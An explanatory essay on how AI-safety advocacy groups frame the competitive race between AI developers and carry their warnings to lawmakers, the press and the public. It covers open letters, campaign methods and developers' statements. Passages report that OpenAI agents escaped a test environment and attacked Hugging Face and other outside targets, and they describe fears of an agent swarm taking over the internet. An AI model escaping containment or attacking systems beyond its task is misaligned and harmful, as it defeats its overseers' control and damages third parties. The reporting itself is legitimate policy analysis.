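# How advocacy groups' warnings about the AI race reach lawmakers, the press and the public

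## Who issues the warnings and what the race argument says

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies compete to build the most capable systems and bring them to market first. Since 2015, and far more loudly since 2023, a loose set of non-profit groups has warned that this competition drives developers to build and release AI faster than they can make it safe. The groups aim the warning mainly at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of them worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all tasks. Their best-known text is probably the March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

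"Race" can mean the company race, in which AI firms compete over products, customers and technical capability, or the US–China race, in which the two states compete for economic and military advantage. Writers on both use "race dynamics" to mean competitive pressure that leads developers or states to move faster and take more risk than they otherwise would.

### The argument

A company that moves first wins customers and investment, and with AI it might win a more lasting advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025), co-written by Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI, describes a "dominance doctrine". On this view, once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, the leader's systems speed up its own progress, and even a small lead grows until no rival can catch up. The paper also describes an "extinction doctrine", on which nobody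 can control a superintelligence, so the winner of the race gains nothing.

According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), building human-level AI without regard for its safety is faster and easier than building it safely. Each company therefore has to fear a rival that skips the safety work. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a paper from the Center for AI Safety, argues that firms with rigorous procedures will be slower and may lose out, and that even those that want to take care "are likely to be swept along by competitive pressures". According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), all of them end up investing less in safety than they would prefer, while their relative positions hardly change.

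Suppose two firms each have a model ready and would like to test it for six more months. If both test, neither gains an advantage, but if only one does, the other takes its customers. Neither can be sure what the other will do, so both release at once. Their competitive positions are the same as if both had waited, but two poorly tested models are now in use. This is a collective action problem, in which choices that make sense for each party leave all of them worse off. Wioletta Dziuda of the University of Chicago and her co-authors derive the same result from a formal model, in which the danger rises with the number of firms.

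States face a harsher version of the race. The Center for AI Safety's paper gives the hypothetical example of military leaders who see a 10 percent chance of losing control of an AI weapon and a 99 percent chance of losing a war without it. Leaders who see the war as a fight for survival may accept the 10 percent risk, even if it is a risk of human extinction.

The same paper cites industrial disasters as evidence that competition does this to companies. Ford, under pressure from imported cars, planned the Pinto in only 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing rushed out an updated airliner to match Airbus, and two crashes killed 346 people. The third case, the Bhopal gas leak of 1984, fits less well, because the plant's owner was cutting maintenance and training as profits fell, not trying to beat anyone to market. We cannot judge from three selected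 disasters how often competition makes products more dangerous and how often it makes them better.

The race argument is also weaker where customers reward caution. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Within days its app had climbed to the top of Apple's download charts, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). But a few days of downloads after a public dispute are weak evidence that buyers will pay for slower testing.

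### Why campaigners ask for rules that bind everyone

If the argument is right, a company that slows down alone loses its place to a less careful one. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gave campaigners an example. The Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, though it said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. At about the same time, Anthropic narrowed its promise to delay dangerous models. Under the new wording, the promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. To campaigners, this comes close to admitting that voluntary restraint depends on what rivals do. Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies could have prevented the race by pushing to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

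Groups that want development to stop extend the point from companies to countries. PauseAI (2024), a protest movement that began in the Netherlands, proposes a treaty signed by all UN member states, with an international agency to approve large training runs. It argues that nobody can expect a country or company to give up its competitive advantage for long while others keep going. Opponents often reply that a pause would only let China win. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about these exchanges, objects that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause". This is mostly fair, though PauseAI's proposal also urges individual countries, above all the United States, to start at once.

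Some people in the AI industry support a milder request than a pause, which would stop some AI development for a time. They want pacing, which means having the tools to slow development deliberately when needed. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on a July 2026 statement in which employees, including Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government to support an international effort to build such tools. They did not ask any company to slow down now. Experts gave Nolan the usual reason for involving a government, which is that no company can credibly slow down by itself and a neutral party would have to check that all of them were following the same rules.

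In 2026, state lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois wrote to the leading AI companies, asking them to reach an agreement with one another, verified by third parties, as a stopgap. The lawmakers stressed that the agreement would not replace legislation, according to a California State Senate press release.

### The organisations

Advocacy organisations issue these warnings. They are non-profits that try to change policy or opinion, as distinct from developers, trade bodies and governments. They fall roughly into two groups, those that grew out of concern about catastrophe and those that grew out of older work on consumer protection, civil rights and digital privacy.

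The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark and four others founded in 2014, wants to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. It publishes open letters, lobbies, buys advertising and grades AI companies. Anthropic came first, with a C+, in the institute's July 2026 index, which Axios summarised in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Center for AI Safety tries to reduce catastrophic risk through research papers and public statements. Its sister organisation, the Action Fund, does political work.

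The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, spent most of its two decades on the technical problem of making a superintelligence safe. It now judges that those efforts have failed to prevent an emergency. MIRI (2025) wrote in its fundraising appeal that the world needs to stop the race through international coordination. It has separate teams for communications and governance. Its staff have also drafted a treaty, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

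ControlAI has the same aim but a narrower method. It asks one lawmaker after another for a meeting, tells them that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and asks them to take a public position. PauseAI organises volunteers and protests in more than 15 countries.

Americans for Responsible Innovation works closer to the centre of Washington politics. Brad Carson, a former congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded it in late 2023 to help policymakers protect the public while fostering innovation. Encode began as a youth organisation and now promotes state laws and builds coalitions. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing an interview about the group, lists its allies as family-first conservatives, grieving mothers, Hollywood actors and AI safety researchers. Encode could belong to either family, since its *Our values and priorities* includes both children's online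 safety and the prevention of AI catastrophe.

In the second family, the AI Now Institute studies the power of technology companies and works through research reports and coalitions. In 2025 it helped assemble a "People's AI Action Plan" to oppose the White House's plan. Public Citizen, a consumer group founded in 1971 with more than 500,000 members and supporters, submits testimony to Congress and criticises bills in the press. Common Sense Media writes legislation to protect children from harmful media and technology. Fight for the Future defends privacy and other digital rights, usually with mass letter campaigns. In March 2026 it started one over AI agents that can read and store whatever is on a user's screen, including encrypted messages (Fight for the Future, 2026).

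The families of advocacy groups find common ground most easily on preemption, a federal rule that overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. A 2026 draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would bar states from regulating the development of AI models. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) condemned it as a proposal that "Big Tech is celebrating". The Tech Oversight Project (2026), another critic of the large technology companies, announced that a coalition of parents, environmentalists, watchdogs and AI safety groups had called on members of Congress in April 2026 to disavow election money from the industry.

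### Which race each group means

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects a problem, a culprit and a remedy. The two families often share a remedy, binding law, but not the rest. The Future of Life Institute blames the companies, and its *Where are the safety teams?* says they "are sacrificing safety for the AI race". MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI also start with the race between companies, but they call for a treaty because a national law would leave foreign developers free to continue. Their argument then has to address China. MIRI keeps a memo, last updated in October 2026, of Chinese statements that suggest a willingness to negotiate. The Center for AI Safety's paper discusses the corporate race and the military race in separate chapters and calls for coordination to end both.

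Americans for Responsible Innovation, by contrast, wants both rules for companies at home and an American advantage abroad. *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* lists "maintaining America's lead" among the group's ten principles, along with avoiding regulatory capture.

AI Now and Public Citizen treat the US–China race mainly as an excuse. According to AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, industry has invoked it since the mid-2010s to resist a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill. Public Citizen called the race "manufactured" in *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Is Dangerous and Reckless*, a statement to a House subcommittee. AI Now's Amba Kak predicted that any question about jobs, water or children would be met with "But what about China?" (AI Now Institute). Common Sense Media and Fight for the Future put less emphasis on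 AI races and focus on how products affect children and privacy.

A lawmaker who meets both families may hear from one that rivalry between the great powers could end in catastrophe, and from the other that lobbyists invented the rivalry. Although it takes some explaining, the two accounts are compatible if the rivalry is exaggerated but could become real because people believe in it. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the idea by the AI news outlet Transformer, takes roughly this position.

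### How a warning travels

Much of the public hears these warnings through the news, often because a reporter needs someone outside the companies to interpret an event. All three people whom Nolan quoted by name on the employees' statement came from non-profits that campaign on AI or monitor it. Groups can also advertise directly to the public. The Future of Life Institute began an $8 million advertising campaign in early 2026 aimed at voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026).

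Private briefings reach lawmakers without going through the public. ControlAI and PauseAI, which have nearly the same goal, disagree about what lawmakers lack. ControlAI (2026) holds that most decision-makers have never had anyone explain the danger to them, so the first task is to explain it. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, two of PauseAI's leaders, da Rui and Fournes, argue that a lawmaker can hear an excellent briefing, believe it and still do nothing, because no voter has ever raised the matter. They report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. She lacked salience, which is how much an issue matters to people when nobody prompts them, as distinct from whether they agree when asked. The two approaches overlap in practice, as ControlAI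 says it has also helped citizens send over 195,000 messages to elected officials.

A group can also write a bill itself. In California, a bill's sponsor is the outside organisation that proposes it and campaigns for it, not the legislator who introduces it. Common Sense Media wrote a bill on children and chatbots in 2025, and after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, the group pursued a ballot measure with similar provisions (CalMatters, 2026). The remaining route is elections, in which groups can back candidates, or make an opponent's donors an issue, as the April 2026 coalition did.

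### Why influence is hard to prove

It is hard to show that a campaign changed a law, because that requires knowing what would have happened without it, and in AI policy several possible causes usually occur together. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic published research warning that the world had no means of pacing AI development. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The employees' statement followed. Over the same two months, the Trump administration was already restricting the release of new models, and the campaign groups were talking to reporters throughout. If Congress had passed a law that August, any of these could have been the cause.

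Skilled campaigning makes it harder to tell whether advocacy groups influence policy. Da Rui and Fournes say that a movement should build its strength in advance and use it when a shock briefly makes change possible. A group that follows this advice will be most active when governments are most likely to act anyway, so its activity and new policy would rise together even if the group had no effect.

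The groups' own accounts also need care because the groups use their results to raise money. In a report that closes with an appeal to donors, ControlAI writes that its work "led to" a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. The claim may well be true, but it does not establish whether the committee would have looked into AI anyway. An outside assessment, *How effective is ControlAI’s parliamentary outreach*, improves on this by comparing the group's rate of recruiting lawmakers with those of earlier British campaigns, such as Friends of the Earth's Big Ask on climate. However, a recruitment rate measures sign-ups rather than what Parliament did.

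Different sources can also credit different people for the same law. The Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, introduces Encode's lawyer Nathan Calvin as a central figure behind SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. The California State Senate credits the law to Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it. Both can be right, but neither description shows how much each man contributed. Documents are better evidence of influence than timing, because a draft that a group circulated before a bill appeared can at least establish where the wording came from. Such a draft doesn't explain why a majority then voted for the bill, and the legislators themselves may give different reasons.

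## How open letters and statements describe the race

Campaigners' open letters stay online with a date and a list of names, so anyone can compare how the warning has changed. Six of them span 2015 to 2025. The Future of Life Institute organised four: *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) and the *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025). Civil society groups at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 signed another, published as AI Now Institute's *As leaders look to international dialogues*. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* appeared during the UN General Assembly in September 2025.

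| Text | Who is racing | What is in danger | Whose authority | Who must act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research Priorities, 2015 | Nobody | The benefits of AI, from unnamed "pitfalls" | AI researchers, including DeepMind's founders | Researchers | Study how to make AI robust and beneficial |
| Asilomar AI Principles, no. 5, 2017 | Teams developing AI | Safety standards | Researchers and executives at a conference | The same teams | Cooperate |
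| Pause Giant AI Experiments, March 2023 | AI labs | Truthful information, jobs, control of civilisation | Published research, OpenAI's own words, the Asilomar principles | AI labs, or governments if the labs refuse | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months |
| AI Now Institute and others, November 2023 | Nobody, though there is a "rapid rollout" | Rights, pay, access to public benefits | A decade of evidence of harm, and the record of other regulated industries | Governments | Enforce existing laws and require testing, liability and sanctions |
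| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Nobody | Human control, health, security, jobs, human rights | Nobel laureates, former heads of state, AI experts | Governments | Agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026 |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Leading AI companies, in a "rush" | Jobs, freedom, dignity, control, security, survival | Experts and public figures | Not stated | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold |

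The Future of Life Institute wrote four of the six letters and statements in the table, so it shows how the institute changed course more clearly than any change in the movement as a whole.

### From research to prohibition

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter recommending more research on making AI systems do what people want, a request that developers could easily accept. DeepMind's founders signed it, as did Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. The letter does not describe AI development as a race. The institute even called the economics that campaigners now blame "a virtuous cycle", in which small improvements in performance are worth large sums and so attract more investment.

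The 23 Asilomar principles came out of a 2017 conference held by the Future of Life Institute in California. The fifth, "Race Avoidance", asks teams developing AI to cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. Conn (2017) explained the principle for the institute in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* and conceded that companies cannot survive if they don't compete. Susan Craw, a professor of AI, told Conn that the principle would be difficult to police and would depend on people accepting it. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*, Bill Hibbard objected that without more openness the public would have to trust "technology elites" to follow the principles and interpret them reasonably. Blue and Hogan (2024) trace this reliance on experts to the meetings on which the institute modelled its conference, where invited biologists drew up rules for genetic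 engineering at Asilomar in the 1970s.

In March 2023 the institute called on all labs to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify, and to use the time to agree on safety protocols. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. It also cited OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems and to limit the growth of the computing power behind them, and replied, "That point is now."

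The 2025 statement drops the time limit. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it.

The prohibition covers less than the pause did in one respect, even though the demands look steadily harsher. A pause would have stopped the next generation of models. The prohibition applies to superintelligence, which did not yet exist, so companies could keep training stronger models until somebody decided that the next one would be a superintelligence. The institute has not settled where that line falls. The statement's preamble describes AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. In the launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's Chase Hardin wrote "most", which sets a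 threshold that a company would cross sooner.

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the pause letter left unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested measuring this by the amount of computation in a training run.

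### Where the word "race" appears

Of the six texts, only the pause letter presents the race as the main problem, with the institute describing AI labs as "locked in an out-of-control race". The red lines call refers to a dangerous "trajectory" but does not mention a race. Neither does the Statement on AI Risk of May 2023, a single sentence about extinction (reported in Goudarzi, 2023).

However, the word "race" is easy to find in the material accompanying the texts. On the web page of the red lines call, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warns of "the current race towards ever more capable and autonomous AI systems". The campaign's social media kit, *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence*, tells supporters to post that AI companies "are racing to build dangerous superintelligent AI". The institute's Max Tegmark said in the launch release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence".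 His figure seems to come from a poll on a different question, in which 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development.

The organisers probably kept the race out of the signed text because every extra claim gives somebody a reason not to sign. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, credits the success of the July 2026 employees' statement on pacing to similar choices. Its drafters avoided terms such as "pause" and "shutdown" and did not spell out the full danger, so people could sign without agreeing about how large the risk is. The institute says the superintelligence statement is meant to create "common knowledge" that many experts and public figures oppose the rush, meaning that each of them can see how many others do. A short text also suits that purpose, because the list of names matters more to it than the reasoning.

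The six texts describe races only between companies or research teams. Asilomar principle 18 comes closest to describing a race between states. It says that countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, but does not mention any other use of AI. In 2023 the institute could answer worries about foreign rivals by saying that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. The 2025 statement calls for a prohibition with no end date, so that answer no longer applies, and the statement gives no other.

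Comparing a signed text with the publicity around it shows how organisers meant to frame an issue, but not how readers understood it. Most readers probably encountered these letters through news reports. Descriptions of the superintelligence statement conflicted from its first day. In the launch release, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Tegmark said in the same release that experts wanted to ban superintelligence, and Bloomberg's headline, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), also used the word "ban".

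### Why people signed the pause letter

A signature is also a poor guide to what the signer believes. In spring 2023, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked early signers of the pause letter why they had signed, for *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023). They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signers with public email addresses and to nearly every early signer connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions, through interviews and written forms, and spoke with 21 signers in person. The respondents lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

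Almost none of these signers had much hope of a pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signer expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter. Six months after the letter, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies.

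The letter's signatories wanted attention from three audiences. Some hoped to help developers who were already uneasy. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, said the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Others wanted to reach governments. Alan Winfield, who studies robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but that regulators would. Others wanted the public to take notice, and the researcher Joe Kwon said he would be happy with that even if the moratorium failed.

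If these answers are typical, the lack of a pause does not by itself make the letter a failure. But attention is a much easier goal to reach than a pause, and the signers gave their answers mostly in late April and early May 2023, when it was clear that the labs had carried on. Some may have remembered their hopes as lower than they were. Struckman and Kupiec also acknowledge that their sample is small and lopsided. Only about a quarter of their emails got an answer, and the tens of thousands who signed later may have had other motives. The students did not interview people who refused to sign, so we cannot tell which beliefs separated them from the signers.

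Many of the signers blamed competitive pressure more than the companies. Phillip Isola of MIT attributed the speed of development to competition, including "market and evolutionary forces". Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan thought a pause unlikely, partly because no company trusted the others to join it. Fewer signers shared the institute's view of what was at stake. James Koppel, a software engineer, thought even a 1 percent chance of human extinction was reason enough not to build a more powerful AI. But a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe, and talked about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and people's emotional attachment to chatbots.

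### Extinction or present harms

People with these different worries could sign the same letter, but organisations fought over them in public. The institute had cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots", to support its claim that AI poses profound risks. Within days, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that harm comes from what people and corporations do with AI, so talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from the builders to the machine. They said such talk also exaggerates what the machine can do, which encourages people to trust it too much, and draws attention away from existing harms, including the exploitation of workers, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

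They also attacked the institute's motives, calling it a "longtermist" organisation, which gives great moral weight to the distant future, and saying that this ideology ignores people whom AI is hurting today. Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that the letter's story about AI benefits the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, later founded an AI company.

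The two sides described the race differently. Gebru and colleagues called it "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", which companies could make differently and regulation should shape. The institute saw a collective action problem, believing that the labs themselves would like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to carry on. If the race is a choice, executives are to blame for it and can stop. I don't think the two accounts exclude each other, since the pursuit of profit is much of what makes it hard to slow down alone. Both lead to regulation, but they differ over what it should cover first.

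In its reply to critics, the institute called present harms and future risks "not mutually exclusive" and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and for rules on liability. It admitted it might be wrong about how soon AI would match people at almost any task, but said the implications would be profound if it was right. The critics overstated their case when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The letter raises propaganda and lost jobs, and it calls for audits, liability and watermarks on synthetic media. They were right that it does not mention exploited workers or stolen data.

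Neither side offered evidence in 2023 on whether warnings about extinction distract people. Researchers have since tested this in experiments.

The groups at the British summit that November made a better argument. AI Now Institute and the other signers asked governments to address "the full range of risks", beginning with those already affecting the public. They argued that a society without the laws and institutions to handle current problems will be unprepared for future ones. Someone who fears extinction can accept this, at least in part, because independent testing and legal liability would help with both current and future risks. Better rules on automated welfare decisions, though, would do little about superintelligence. The signers included both the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank concerned with extreme risks, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns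 against bias in AI.

### Three visions of the future

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue that the opposing camps think more alike than they admit. They studied "sociotechnical imaginaries", the shared visions of technology's future that shape what institutions do, using one manifesto-like text for each of three camps. MIRI's *The Problem* represented those who fear extinction, and the research philosophy of Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represented critics of present harms. A manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen represented the "accelerationists", who want AI to develop as fast as possible. The researchers asked of each text what future it describes, who wins and loses and by what values, what part science plays, and how much power people have to change course.

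MIRI describes an arms race and wants a global "off switch". Andreessen credits markets and technology with nearly everything good and treats regulators as an obstacle. DAIR wants communities to help design technology and to be free to refuse it. Despite these differences, Oldenburg and Papyshev find the same determinism in all three. They argue that each camp presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy, and that this narrows the policies governments consider.

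I find the claim of determinism less convincing than the description of the differences. Almost any warning, including those about smoking and floods, takes the form "Unless we act, something bad will happen," and someone who gives such a warning believes that people can act. In its text, DAIR insists on the right not to build a technology at all, which is hard to square with determinism. The method also limits the result, because one text cannot represent a camp and a search for manifestos is likely to find people who are sure of their remedy.

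The authors also find similar thinking in government policy, such as a 2023 US executive order that used an amount of computation to decide which models needed oversight. This is only a resemblance, and they say they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers, whether through lobbying, the media or some other route.

### Signing together

Since 2023 the two sides have sometimes signed the same text, usually one that leaves their disagreement open. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* endorsed no particular red line. Their examples run from mass surveillance and chatbots that manipulate children to AI control of nuclear weapons, so signers could support the call for different reasons. Kate Crawford, a prominent critic of the AI industry, signed alongside Connected by Data, the Center for Digital Democracy, the Center for AI Safety and PauseAI. OpenAI's chief scientist and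 the Chinese developer Z.ai also signed, which suggests that the call demanded little of any one company. Neither AI Now nor DAIR is on the list of organisations that signed.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, which the Future of Life Institute also promoted, is more specific, with 34 principles on matters such as human control and corporate accountability. Its signatories include Public Citizen, the American Federation of Teachers and the conservative media figure Steve Bannon. Among its supporters, the race has acquired a new meaning. Tegmark told Dawn that the world was on the path of a "race to replace", in which a few powerful companies try to build machines that can do every human job. The institute's summary of the declaration warns of replacement and of power concentrated in unaccountable institutions. Three years earlier, Gebru and her colleagues had accused the institute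 of ignoring harms that included the concentration of power.

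## What developers have said, and how campaigners use it

Campaigners who warn about the AI race usually support their warnings by quoting AI developers. They reuse a small set of statements by the developers' founders, executives and staff in press releases, opinion articles and open letters. They can present the same statement as expert testimony or as evidence of bad faith.

### The statements they quote

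OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, when it was a research non-profit without a commercial product. It said it worried about late-stage development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. It suggested that this would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Critics can try to hold OpenAI to this promise, although OpenAI decides which rivals share its values.

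On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it alongside academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Signing did not commit the executives' companies to any action, so they could keep racing without breaking their word.

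Employees have been more specific about what goes wrong inside the companies. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "right to warn" letter. They wanted protection from retaliation and complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They also wrote that "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", a complaint about profit that would apply even to a company with no rivals.

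The staff letter of 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), comes much closer to the campaigners' argument. The signers warned that AI may soon automate AI research, and that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the resulting acceleration. They asked the US government to support work on tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signers on the first day (Stan, 2026) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026), including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and several of Anthropic's founders.

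Most of their colleagues did not sign the letter. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces an early tally by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatures from each company by its headcount on LinkedIn. Nearly 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, about 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. The headcounts presumably include sales and office staff, so the share among researchers should be higher. Even so, the letter is better evidence of senior scientists' views than of the typical employee's.

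The statements that campaigners used most in late 2026 came within five days of one another. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), he said that both companies were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of making AI behave as intended, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. In *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a surge of public attention after Coxon's post.

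On 12 September Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

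His plan has three steps. First, frontier developers would give outside evaluators employee-like access inside their companies, to check that the companies keep their safety commitments. This is the only step Anthropic promised to take on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

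Altman had moved towards this position over the summer. In July he told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). After Amodei's essay he wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised access for evaluators too (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). Two days later, White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reported mixed reactions among policymakers.

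### Executives as expert witnesses

Within the week, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, published an article in Fortune, *The people building the most powerful AI* (Carson, 2026). It describes Coxon's resignation, then Amodei's essay and Altman's agreement, and then the OpenAI incident. Carson's main point is that people who had worked inside the laboratories, as well as two chief executives, were now giving the same warnings that outside researchers and policymakers had been giving for some time. He thinks this makes it much harder to argue that regulation can wait.

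The reasoning is sound, though limited. Developers see models months before anyone else does, so lawmakers who cannot inspect an unreleased system have good reason to listen to them. Carson points out that the most capable and dangerous models are those still in training and testing, which the public never uses.

But Carson uses the executives' authority to support more than they said. The headline is a call for Congress to listen to people who are "telling us to slow down", but none of his three demands would directly slow AI development. He wants companies to be legally required to report serious incidents, including those during internal training and testing, and to preserve the logs. He wants independent auditors, working with government examiners, to have guaranteed access. He also wants binding standards for high-risk internal tests, with more openness about how companies use AI in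 their own research.

Amodei's essay supports the demand for auditors well. He offered evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Carson welcomes the offer but asks whether oversight of such powerful systems should depend on voluntary commitments at all, using a concession from the industry to argue for a law. Carson's case for the binding standards, though, relies more on Amodei's warnings than on his policy recommendations.

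Campaigners quote developers who also hold views that count against the campaigners' case. In the same essay, Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, which is a reason to develop it quickly, but Carson does not mention this. A reader who trusts Amodei on the dangers needs a reason to discount him on the benefits, such as that he has more to gain from promising cures than from predicting disasters.

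### Believing the warning but not the speaker

Fight for the Future responded to the same events on 14 September without Carson's deference. In *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the group's director, Evan Greer, said, "We can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say." In her next sentence, she urged people to take the same billionaires seriously when they call their technology dangerous.

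Read literally, the two sentences contradict each other, but they make sense if Greer is treating the warning as an admission. A manufacturer has less reason to make up a danger in his own product than to claim it is safe, so his warning is more believable. So she accepts the executives' account of the danger and rejects their advice on policy. She said that they think they are best placed to write AI policy for everyone, and that "we think that's horseshit". She wants Congress to hear from independent experts, civil society and the communities that AI affects most, and to avoid rules that would undermine open-source models or entrench the largest companies.

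This appeals to a digital rights group because Greer could use the alarm about rogue agents to demand accountability for harm that companies have already done, without endorsing Amodei or his plan. She also came closer to the language of catastrophe than critics of present harms did in 2023, saying that unregulated AI threatens human rights and liberty, "if not humanity itself".

Distrust of executives' policy advice also applies to their warnings. If they would say anything that serves them, they might exaggerate the danger too, and then their warning proves nothing. Greer would need the independent experts to establish the danger, and her short statement does not cite any.

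### The charge of hypocrisy

The Center for AI Safety collected Amodei's signature in 2023 but later criticized his company in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which went online on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signers conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They write that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They also accuse it of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation.

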